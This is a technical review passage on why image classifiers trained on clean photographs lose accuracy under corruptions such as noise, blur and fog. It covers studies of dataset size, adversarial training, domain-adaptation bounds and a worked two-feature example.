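$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ood}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}) + \frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

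The last fraction measures how far a random direction points along the classifier's weights, and is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.018. If the other quantities are moderate, every linear classifier lies almost exactly on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Because this slope depends only on the shift, training on more clean images changes $\theta$ and moves the classifier along the line, but cannot change the line itself.

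This argument assumes the training data contain no information about $\Delta$. Miller and colleagues point out that data from another source could contain such information and lift a model above the line. By the same reasoning, an augmentation that resembles a corruption could too.

Gaussian noise breaks another assumption. Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. Neighbouring pixels tend to get lighter or darker together, for example, and rarely in opposite directions. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which describes this pattern of variation, and let the corruption add independent noise of standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value. The two accuracies then become

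$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ood}}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta + s^2\|\theta\|^2}}$$

Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can now differ widely under noise. A classifier that relies on directions in which clean images hardly vary has a small $\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta$ compared with $\|\theta\|^2$, so the added noise term dominates and its accuracy falls sharply. If the noise varied in the same pattern as the images, both classifiers' denominators would grow by the same factor and the linear relationship between clean and noisy accuracy would return.

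Miller and colleagues tested this prediction by giving the noise the same covariance as CIFAR-10's images while keeping its strength similar. $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The model's explanation of what makes Gaussian noise unusual was correct, even though two round clouds are far simpler than a collection of photographs.

The experiment with subsets of CIFAR-10 covered fog but none of the noise corruptions. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy under noise poorly, so more data could help there by more or less than a trend line would suggest. The fog result therefore does not show that more photographs never give effective robustness on CIFAR-10-C.

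### Fewer images on ImageNet

Taori and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ImageNet, but tested the networks on ImageNetV2. Other researchers collected this set of new photographs by closely following the procedure for ImageNet's original test set. People do about equally well on both sets, while ordinary networks lose accuracy on the new one. The photographs are unmodified, so this is a natural shift and not a corruption.

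One experiment reduced ImageNet's training set of about 1.2 million images by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, leaving fewer than 40,000 images in the smallest subset. Networks trained on larger subsets were more accurate on both test sets, but their effective robustness did not improve. Training on fewer classes (500, 250 or 125) also lowered accuracy without affecting effective robustness.

Some much larger training sets did help. Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models, including 30 trained on far more data than the standard training set contains. The table shows their results for four of these on ImageNetV2.

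| Network | Extra training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images | −0.23 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | JFT-300M | +1.1 points |
| ResNeXt (several versions) | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 points |
| ResNet-152 | Images from 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 points |

The ResNet-101 was trained on about 300 times as much data as a standard ImageNet model and gained no effective robustness. EfficientNet-L2 used the same collection and gained 1.1 points, so the number of images cannot explain the difference between the two. That gain only reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

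Taori and colleagues give two reasons why their smaller experiment might have missed a benefit of larger datasets. It used only random subsets of one collection, so the larger subsets did not add new kinds of images. More data may also add effective robustness only once in-distribution accuracy is close to its maximum, which would take more images than ImageNet has.

These results may not apply to blur or noise. Across the models with extra data or a method intended to improve robustness, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. A training set could therefore improve one and barely affect the other. In both the ImageNetV2 and fog experiments, though, adding more images from the same source moved networks along the existing trend.

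### Training that penalises sensitivity to small changes

More photographs seem to help more when the training method also requires the network to resist small changes to each one. In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) studied this on CIFAR-10 using adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small changes chosen to mislead it. One version limited the change to each pixel value to 2/255 of the full range, and another limited the total size of the change across the image.

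Yi and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 in this way on sets of 10,000 to 50,000 photographs, in steps of 10,000. In both versions, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose with the number of photographs. This is direct evidence that more photographs from CIFAR-10's own source improve accuracy on the corrupted images, without the change of source that complicates Geiping and colleagues' experiment.

This result does not establish effective robustness, since the networks' clean accuracy presumably rose as well. The networks with more data probably also trained for longer. Yi and colleagues describe 200 passes through the training set and mention no adjustment for its size. If they made none, the networks trained on 50,000 images had five times as many updates as those trained on 10,000.

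The training method had a large effect even with the number of photographs fixed at 50,000. The table shows the accuracies of some methods at severity 5.

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial, total change limited | Adversarial, each pixel value limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.82% | 94.93% | 93.48% |
| Gaussian noise | 34.75% | 70.39% | 80.18% |
| Defocus blur | 59.85% | 72.77% | 77.71% |
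| Fog | 67.03% | 51.08% | 41.00% |
| Contrast | 36.83% | 19.49% | 16.10% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 57.75% | 71.00% | 73.78% |

The gap at this severity fell from 37.1 points with standard training to 23.9 and 19.7, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. But in the AugMix comparison described earlier, adversarial training more than tripled the clean error rate. Yi and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted images first rises and then falls as the permitted size of the change increases. Their networks also became less accurate on images with fog or changed contrast. They suspect that these corruptions shrink the range of pixel values, which makes a change of fixed size too large relative to that range.

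Yi and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much worse a network can do on shifted data than on its training images. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{extra penalty on shifted data} \;\le\; \epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training images, $M$ is the largest possible penalty, and $K$ depends on the size and variety of the images and on how large a shift the limit has to cover. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how much small changes to the training images can alter the network's penalty. More images shrink the second term towards zero but leave $\epsilon$ in place, and the role of adversarial training is to make $\epsilon$ small. For real photographs, $K$ is so large that the formula cannot predict an actual accuracy. It does, however, separate what more data can do from what it cannot do without a change in the training method.

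Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that more data helped a lot under an even stricter requirement. They measured certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a calculation proves that no change up to a certain size can alter the answer. To make this calculation possible, they built networks whose output never changes by more than the input does. Such a network's correct answer is safe against any change of length up to $\varepsilon$ if the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. They used $\varepsilon = 36/255$, or about 0.14, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

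They trained these networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes over smaller subsets so that total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the dataset added about five points of certified accuracy. Training longer without adding images helped much less. Certified accuracy reached about 62% with the full training set and kept rising when they added synthetic images, although the gains shrank if the network stayed the same size.

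Part of Prach and Lampert's explanation is that a standard network can use very faint patterns that a certified one cannot. They split CIFAR-10's images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along them, and removed the 512 largest. The rest accounted for only 2% of the variation, but a standard network trained on them still labelled 85% of test images correctly. A network built for certification and trained on the same components reached only 9% certified accuracy even on its training images, which is no better than guessing. Such a network has to learn from the stronger patterns, which seem to require more examples. Prach and Lampert also constructed an artificial problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but the number of examples needed for a robust one grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

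Unlike accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, certified accuracy covers every possible change to an image, but only up to a very small size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} = 0.55$, nearly four times the limit that Prach and Lampert used. Their five points per doubling therefore cannot be converted into points on blurred or noisy images. The result does show that CIFAR-10's photographs contain information about stable patterns that standard training doesn't use, and that more photographs supply more of it.

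### Models trained on millions or billions of images

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest range of dataset sizes. It compares 36 existing image models trained on between 1.2 million and about 22 billion images. The researchers tested each model on six categories of altered image: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture, inserted objects, artistic renditions, and the corruptions of ImageNet-C.

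Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration. When they could not match altered images with their originals, they estimated it as

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{altered accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

This rate is the gap divided by clean accuracy, so a lower rate means a smaller relative gap. It compares each model with its own clean accuracy rather than with a trend across models, so it does not measure effective robustness.

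Averaged over the six categories, the rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. Over the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, that adds up to about 13 points. But the models with more data also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two sizes. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, they obtained

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

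A tenfold increase in data now lowers the rate by only 0.46 points, or about two points over the whole range, while a tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by 12.5 points. Separating the two effects is uncertain because there are only 36 models and data and parameter count are related, but in this estimate data alone explains little of the original trend. ImageNet-C also makes up only one sixth of the average, so neither figure measures the effect of data on corruptions specifically.

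The kind of data seems to matter at least as much as the quantity. The most robust model, with an average success rate of 10.3%, was the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million carefully selected, unlabelled images. Two SigLIP models came close to this rate but used about 155 times as many images, collected from the web. Most versions of CLIP, which learns from web images and their captions, did worse than the size of their training sets would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect the quality of the web data is the reason. Within a given CLIP design, however, the versions trained on more data were almost always more robust.

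These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of selection, because the models also differ in design and training method. A collection of a billion web images also covers more kinds of picture than ImageNet and may already include blurred or noisy ones, so an improvement could just as easily come from its variety as from its size.

### Comparing models from different sources

Effective robustness is also harder to interpret when models were trained on different datasets, because the result depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, using models trained on either ImageNet or YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. ImageNetV2 was the out-of-distribution test set for both.

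When they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly appeared more robust. Predicting it from accuracy on held-out YFCC images instead made the ImageNet models appear more robust, even though the models and their ImageNetV2 scores were the same.

This reversal occurs because a model tends to score lower on a test set from someone else's source. The trend line then predicts a low out-of-distribution accuracy for it, and an ordinary result looks like an achievement. Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict from both in-distribution accuracies at once:

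$$\text{logit}\big(\beta(x, y)\big) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two in-distribution test sets, and $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ are fitted across many models. The logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, stretches the axes much as the probit does. Effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy.

They also applied this to 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of the two. The unfamiliar test set was CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected equivalent of CIFAR-10's test set. The ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points when the formula used only CIFAR-10 accuracy. This fell to 0.56 points when the formula also used ImageNet accuracy, so most of the apparent advantage had come from the choice of test set.

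The same problem affects any estimate of effective robustness for Geiping and colleagues' networks. These networks were trained on the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, so even clean CIFAR-10 images are out of distribution for them. Miller and colleagues also trained networks on that part and found them above the usual line for CIFAR-10.2. Comparing blurred with clean training is safer because both networks used photographs from the same source. A network trained on enough clean photographs matches the blur-trained network on either set of clean test images, but the blur-trained network outperforms every clean-trained network tested on corrupted images. Its effective robustness relative to those networks is therefore positive whichever clean test set is used.

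### Do these results support a ceiling?

None of these experiments measured the ceiling that Geiping and colleagues estimated. The largest CIFAR-10 training sets had 40,000 or 50,000 photographs, too few to show whether accuracy levels off.

If a trend line is straight on probit axes, corrupted accuracy on the line approaches 100% as clean accuracy does. More data stops raising corrupted accuracy along the line only if clean accuracy levels off below 100%. On the invented line in the table above, a network whose clean accuracy levels off at 95% cannot exceed 74% on corrupted images, however many images it trains on. An augmentation that raises corrupted accuracy above the line can exceed this limit.

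The trend line also makes the ceiling on corrupted images more uncertain than the one on clean images. The two curves that fitted Geiping and colleagues' CINIC-10 results almost equally well level off at 86.7% and 89.8%. On the same invented line, those ceilings become about 54% and 61% on corrupted images, so the difference between them doubles from about three points to about six.

In the fog experiment, more photographs improved accuracy in fog only along with clean accuracy, so a limit on clean accuracy would also limit accuracy in fog. The adversarial and certified results suggest that any such limit depends on the training method as well as the photographs. Predictions from clean accuracy are much weaker for Gaussian noise, because networks with equal clean accuracy already differ widely in their accuracy on noisy images.

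## Why do more clean images not teach a network to recognise corrupted ones?

More clean images bring a network closer to the best rule for classifying clean images, which is usually not the best rule for corrupted ones. Fine detail helps identify objects in clean images, so standard training makes the network rely on it heavily. When noise or blur damages that detail, the network makes mistakes that a rule less reliant on it would avoid. Clean images do not show which details a corruption will damage, so adding more of them does not correct this reliance.

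### Three parts of the error

Let $h_n$ be the rule that a network learns from $n$ clean images, $h_{\text{clean}}$ the best possible rule for clean images and $h_{\text{corr}}$ the best possible rule for corrupted ones. If $\varepsilon_c(h)$ is the error rate of rule $h$ on corrupted images, then

$$\varepsilon_c(h_n) = \underbrace{\varepsilon_c(h_{\text{corr}})}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_c(h_{\text{clean}}) - \varepsilon_c(h_{\text{corr}})}_{\text{cost of the clean rule}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_c(h_n) - \varepsilon_c(h_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

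Lost information causes the error that remains even with the best rule for corrupted images, for example when thick fog hides a ship completely. This error also includes the few mistakes that no rule could avoid on clean images. Mismatch error is the extra error from using a rule suited to clean images. Estimation error arises because the network has seen a limited number of images and has not quite learned that rule.

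Only the estimation error depends on $n$. As the dataset grows, $h_n$ approaches $h_{\text{clean}}$, and the error on corrupted images approaches the sum of the other two parts. This would produce an accuracy ceiling like the one Geiping and colleagues estimated. Augmentation can raise accuracy above that ceiling because it changes the training images, and therefore the rule that training approaches.

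The split is less clear for real photographs. Many different rules could classify every clean photograph correctly and still disagree about noisy ones, so there may be no single best clean rule. The network's design and training method then influence which rule it learns, and therefore its error on corrupted images. Estimation error can also be negative, because an imperfect clean rule may happen to classify noisy images better than the best clean rule does.

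### A worked example with two features

Suppose each image has only two features and belongs to one of two equally common classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. The coarse feature $x_1$, which might describe an object's overall shape, follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1. The fine feature $x_2$, which might describe its texture, has mean $3y$ and variance 1. The features vary independently within each class. On clean images, the fine feature separates the classes much better.

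Consider rules that predict the sign of $x_1 + w x_2$, where $w$ is the weight on the fine feature. If a corruption adds independent noise of variance 25 to $x_2$, its variance rises from 1 to 26. The accuracies are

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+3w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right), \qquad A_{\text{noisy}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+3w}{\sqrt{1+26w^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The best weight for each kind of image is the feature's mean divided by its variance, relative to the same ratio for $x_1$. That gives $w = 3$ for clean images and $w = 3/26 \approx 0.115$ for noisy ones.

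| Rule | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse feature only, $w = 0$ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 points |
| Best for noisy images, $w = 0.115$ | 90.9% | 87.7% | 3.2 points |
| Compromise, $w = 0.3$ | 96.6% | 85.1% | 11.5 points |
| Best for clean images, $w = 3$ | 99.9% | 74.3% | 25.6 points |

The rule that works best on clean images loses 25.6 points of accuracy under noise. Even the best rule for noisy images reaches only 87.7%, so 12.2 of those points are lost because the noise destroyed information. The other 13.4 are lost because the clean-image rule relies too much on the fine feature.

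More clean examples would not recover those 13.4 points. Suppose a learner estimates the two weights by averaging $y x_1$ and $y x_2$ over its examples. With ten examples, $w$ is typically between about 2.2 and 4.4, and accuracy under noise falls from 75.0% to 73.6% across that range. With a thousand, $w$ is usually within about 0.1 of 3, and accuracy under noise is very close to 74.3%. Real photographs are much harder to learn from, so estimation error matters more with them, and extra clean images do raise accuracy on corrupted ones.

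The clean examples also can't show which feature the noise will affect. If the same noise hit $x_1$ instead, the best rule would almost ignore $x_1$ and be right 99.9% of the time, while the clean rule would be right 95.5% of the time. The best weights for the two corruptions are nearly opposite, even though the clean data are identical.

A learner also trained on noisy examples would learn that $x_2$ is sometimes unreliable. The compromise, $w = 0.3$, is almost exactly the weight that gives the highest average accuracy on an even mixture of clean and noisy examples. It is 10.8 points more accurate than the clean rule on noisy images and 3.4 points less accurate on clean ones, a trade-off that augmentation might also produce. The rule with no gap between clean and noisy accuracy is less accurate than the compromise on both kinds of image.

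### What a general bound allows

The example uses a known corruption and simple features. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit that applies to any two distributions, which they call the source and the target. Here the source is clean images and the target is corrupted ones. For two-class problems, every rule $h$ in a class of rules $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

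$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{D}_S, \mathcal{D}_T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the rule's error on corrupted images. The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error on clean images in general, not just on its training set. More clean training images can reduce this term.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how differently the rules in the class behave on the two kinds of image. Take any two rules and compare how often they disagree on clean images with how often they disagree on corrupted ones. Half the divergence is the largest difference that any pair of rules can produce:

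$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{\mathcal{D}_S}[h \ne h'] - \Pr_{\mathcal{D}_T}[h \ne h']\Big|$$

Finally, $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error on clean and corrupted images that any single rule in the class can achieve, and $h^*$ is the rule that achieves it. If $\lambda$ is large, no rule in the class does well on both.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$. On corrupted images, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. This disagreement rate exceeds the rate on clean images by at most half the divergence. On clean images, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two rules' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

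In practice, the divergence has to come from samples. With $m$ unlabelled images of each kind, Ben-David and colleagues replace it with an estimate and add

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is, and the bound then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Larger samples shrink this allowance for sampling error but not the divergence itself.

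So the right-hand side can still be far above zero even with unlimited clean images. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a large value does not prove that the error is large. Suppose the two-feature example had a third feature that was unrelated to the class, and noise affected only that feature. The best clean rule would ignore it and have no gap. The divergence could still be large, because it considers every pair of candidate rules, including pairs that use the third feature.

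Even when a gap exists, the bound can greatly overstate it. In the original example, if the class contains every rule that compares a weighted sum of the two features with a threshold, the compromise rule gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.18. Two rules that place thresholds on $x_2$ at $-4.7$ and $4.7$ disagree on 95.5% of clean images and 56.5% of noisy ones, so half the divergence is at least 0.39. The bound on the best clean rule's error under noise is therefore at least 57%, while its actual error is 25.7%. For a large network, which can probably learn to tell noisy photographs from clean ones almost perfectly, the bound may exceed 100%.

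Ben-David and colleagues also considered learners that have some labelled target images and minimise $\alpha\varepsilon_T + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon_S$, estimated from the training data. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda\right)$$

Giving more weight to corrupted images reduces this difference, but adding clean ones does not. This applies less directly to an augmentation that only resembles the test corruption, because the augmented images are another source. Such an augmentation can help if its images diverge less from the corrupted images than clean images do.

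### Do real networks rely on fine detail?

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They split each image into two parts using a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very narrow. The low-frequency part contained the patterns within a radius $r$ of the centre of the transform, which keep broad shapes and shading. The high-frequency part contained the rest, which capture variation over a few pixels, such as fine texture and sharp edges.

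With $r = 12$, Wang and colleagues found test photographs whose low-frequency part looked almost the same as the original to a person but was misclassified by a ResNet-18. The network correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which people could barely see anything. The researchers selected eight such photographs as illustrations, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

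They also trained networks on only one part of each photograph and tested them on complete photographs.

| Radius $r$ | Accuracy after training on the low-frequency part | Accuracy after training on the high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Networks trained only on high-frequency detail did little better than guessing, except at the smallest radius, where "high-frequency" includes quite broad patterns. This does not show that fine detail is useless, because the complete test photographs also contained broad shapes and shading that these networks had never seen. Their accuracy therefore depended on how well they coped with that change as well as on how much they had learned. The experiment by Prach and Lampert described earlier is better evidence of whether fine detail is useful, because it removed the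 strongest components from the test images too, and a standard network still classified most of them correctly.

The order of learning also fits the two-feature example. A network trained on correctly labelled images learned low-frequency patterns first. After one pass through the data, it classified about 40% of the training images correctly from their low-frequency part at $r = 4$. It used finer detail later, as its training accuracy rose. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that broad shapes no longer predicted the class, the network had to memorise the images and no longer learned low-frequency patterns first.

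In another test, Wang and colleagues made a trained network less sensitive to fine detail without retraining it. The network's first layer applies small grids of weights, called filters, to each part of the image. They smoothed these filters by adding a multiple of the neighbouring weights to every weight. The strongest smoothing raised accuracy under a standard adversarial attack from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 63.1%. Much of the drop in clean accuracy may come from not retraining the later layers, which had learned to work with the original filters. Adversarial training, which adjusts the whole network, reached 40.3% under the same attack, with a clean accuracy of 70.7%.

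### Early layers become less stable during training

If networks learn coarse features before fine ones, their response to corruption might worsen as training on clean images continues. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that it did worsen in the layers nearest the input. They gave a ResNet-18 clean and corrupted versions of the same images at different points in training and compared the features each layer produced.

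One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two sets of features arrange the same images relative to one another. A high value means that images with similar features when clean still have similar features when corrupted. The other measure estimates mutual information, which is how much can be learned about a clean image's features from those of its corrupted version. In the early layers, both measures peaked near the start of training and then declined, and CKA fell further when the corruption was more severe. The deeper layers showed no comparable decline.

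Stable features aren't necessarily useful, since a layer that gave the same output for every image would be perfectly stable. Yang and colleagues therefore also took early layers from different points in training, froze them and retrained the rest of the network. When the frozen layers came from early in training, the loss changed less under perturbations of the input images.

They then developed two training methods. Early-Phase Stabilization stops updating the early layers after a chosen point while the rest of the network continues to learn. Asymmetric Weight Reversion returns the early layers to a previous state partway through training and then updates them very slowly. A standard ResNet-50 reached 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Stabilization raised this to 42.5% and reversion to 43.1%, without extra images or strong augmentation. Reversion combined with a stronger training recipe reached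 46.5%.

The benefit varied widely between networks. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, reversion lowered the average mCE over four corruption benchmarks by 11.5 points for a WideResNet-50, but by less than two points for each of the four other networks. Reversion can also reduce clean accuracy. For a ResNet-50 with AugMix, it lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 71.7 to 68.9 and clean accuracy from 76.1% to 74.1%. Stabilization lowered the mCE less, to 70.8, but left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 76.2%.

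Tests of when to freeze the early layers raise doubts about the explanation. Yang and colleagues stopped updating the early layers of a ResNet-18 at points from epoch 0 to epoch 40, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Every stopping point gave higher accuracy on corrupted images than standard training, though later ones gave slightly less improvement. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves the early layers at their random starting values, so the benefit at that setting cannot come from preserving what they learned early in training. It may instead come from preventing those layers from adapting to fine detail in clean images. Both explanations are consistent with learning from clean images reducing accuracy on corrupted ones, but only the first requires robust features to emerge during training.

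In *Suppress and Diversify*, a partly overlapping team examined differences between layers rather than changes over time. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, took a ResNet-18 that had already finished training and measured how strongly each feature responded to a corruption. If $x$ is a clean image, $h(x)$ its corrupted version, and $z$ and $\hat z$ the corresponding values of a feature, their measure is

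$$D = \frac{\|z - \hat z\|}{\|x - h(x)\|}$$

They called a feature robust if $D$ was below a chosen threshold. The share of robust features fell from the early layers to the deeper ones under both Gaussian noise and fog. The other corruptions followed a similar pattern.

They also switched off half of the features in the first layer and trained a new final layer on clean images. For all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, the gap was smaller when they kept the more stable half than when they kept the less stable half, so the stability of the early features affects the network's answer.

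One training method selects stable filters in an early layer, replaces the others with flipped or rearranged copies of them, and by default stops updating that layer. The results depended on where in the network this change was made.

| Where the ResNet-18 was changed | Clean ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 69.2% | 32.9% |
| First position | 68.6% | 34.8% |
| Third position | 69.1% | 33.2% |
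| Fifth position | 68.6% | 33.0% |
| Seventh position | 67.7% | 32.1% |
| Ninth position | 66.5% | 30.6% |

The method uses images with altered contrast and added noise to decide which filters are stable, so it doesn't test clean data alone. Both effects resemble ImageNet-C corruptions. Selecting filters with a different measure of stability raised corrupted accuracy further, to 36.8%, but lowered clean accuracy to 67.4%. The compromise rule also improved accuracy on corrupted images while reducing it on clean ones.

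The two studies do not conflict, because early layers can become less stable during training and still end up more stable than deeper layers. The studies also use different measures. CKA compares the arrangement of many images, while $D$ measures changes in individual features. Small changes in the early layers can grow as later layers process them, which would explain why changing the first layers helped most in *Suppress and Diversify*.

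Augmentation seems to act in a different part of the network. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, AugMix and two other training methods narrowed the gap mainly in deeper layers and left the earliest layers almost unchanged. Neither study varied the number of training images, so their evidence is about how networks use clean images, not how many they need.

### Could more data favour robust features?

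A larger dataset might help indirectly by leading the network to rely more on features that survive corruption, as happens in some problems. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies two classes that form round clouds, as in the model by Miller and colleagues. A single example can be enough to learn an accurate rule for clean data. Learning a rule that also withstands small worst-case changes takes many more examples, but with enough of them, the average of the examples, adjusted for class, gives such a rule.

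In that problem, the best rule for clean data is already robust, so more data only need to reduce the estimation error. The two-feature example would behave similarly if noise of variance 25 affected both features equally. The rule $w = 3$ would then remain the best and reach 73.2% under noise. The gap would be slightly larger than before, but all of it would come from information lost to the noise.

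Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed the opposite case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. One feature matches the class 95% of the time, and many others each contain a very faint signal. Averaging the faint features gives an accuracy above 99%, so the most accurate rule on clean data depends on them. An adversary can reverse the average by shifting each faint feature slightly in the wrong direction. As a result, any rule with at least 99% clean accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack, even with unlimited training data.

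This result does not apply directly to noise, because random changes partly cancel out when the features are averaged. With 3,000 faint features, each just strong enough for their average to be 99.9% accurate, random noise of the same typical size as the adversary's changes would leave accuracy at 99.9%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that more data need not produce adversarial robustness, but whether a corruption causes a lasting loss of accuracy depends on which features it damages and how severely.

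In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues used real photographs to test whether fragile features were accidents of a limited training set. They changed CIFAR-10 photographs very slightly so that a standard network would assign them to a different class, then labelled them with that class, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still did well on the original test photographs with their correct labels. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that help to classify new photographs. Because these patterns are not coincidences, a network trained on more clean data would still learn to rely on them.

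Ilyas and colleagues also made a version of the training set that mainly kept the features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on this version produced a network with good accuracy on both ordinary and adversarially perturbed test images. The improvement came from changing the content of the training images, as in the single-copy augmentation runs of Geiping and colleagues.

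Such results do not rule out rules that are both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real image classification does not inherently require a trade-off between the two, because images from different classes are generally far enough apart for a rule to tolerate small changes without confusing the classes. But training on clean images does not particularly favour such a rule over an equally accurate but fragile one.

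A classifier can keep relying on an unreliable feature even as its dataset grows. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) examines a shortcut feature that agrees with the label for most training images but not for a small minority. It analyses the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. Those weights grase with the size of the dataset, probably because a larger dataset includes more rare and difficult images. A classifier that used only the reliable feature would need weights large enough for every image. If the shortcut handles the majority, the reliable feature needs only enough weight for the minority, so the max-margin classifier uses both. If new images arrive in the same proportions, the minority remains much smaller than the whole dataset, and using the shortcut still allows smaller weights.

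Prach and Lampert found that the amount of data was the main factor in robust performance, but their networks had to resist small changes by design. Standard training on clean images does not impose this requirement, however many images are used.

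## What does training on blurred images improve, and what does it cost?

Adding blurred images to the training set makes a network much better at recognising blurred test images, and often lowers its accuracy on sharp ones by less than a percentage point. Blurring just 10% to 20% of the training images gives most of the gain. A network trained only on strongly blurred images does badly on sharp ones. Training on blurred images can also help with noise and compression, though not in every experiment, and it does little for low contrast or fog.

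### What blur removes from a picture

In the weighted average that Gaussian blur takes around each pixel, a pixel $u$ columns and $v$ rows away gets the weight

$$G_\sigma(u,v) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 1$ pixel, the pixel itself contributes about 16% of its new value and each of its four nearest neighbours about 10%.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a pattern of light and dark stripes with $f$ cycles per pixel, whose brightness varies as $\cos(2\pi f x)$. If $g_\sigma$ is the bell curve along one axis, its symmetry cancels the sine terms in the average and leaves

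$$\int g_\sigma(u)\cos\big(2\pi f(x-u)\big)\,du = H(f)\cos(2\pi f x), \qquad H(f) = \exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2)$$

Blurring leaves the stripes' position and width unchanged but shrinks their contrast by the factor $H(f)$, called the transfer function. Any image is a sum of such wave patterns, so the transfer function describes everything the blur does.

For $\sigma = 1$, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels ($f = 0.05$) keeps 95% of its contrast, and one that repeats every four pixels ($f = 0.25$) keeps 29%. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, which alternates from one pixel to the next ($f = 0.5$), keeps 0.7%, or about 1.4% if the program samples the bell curve at whole pixels.

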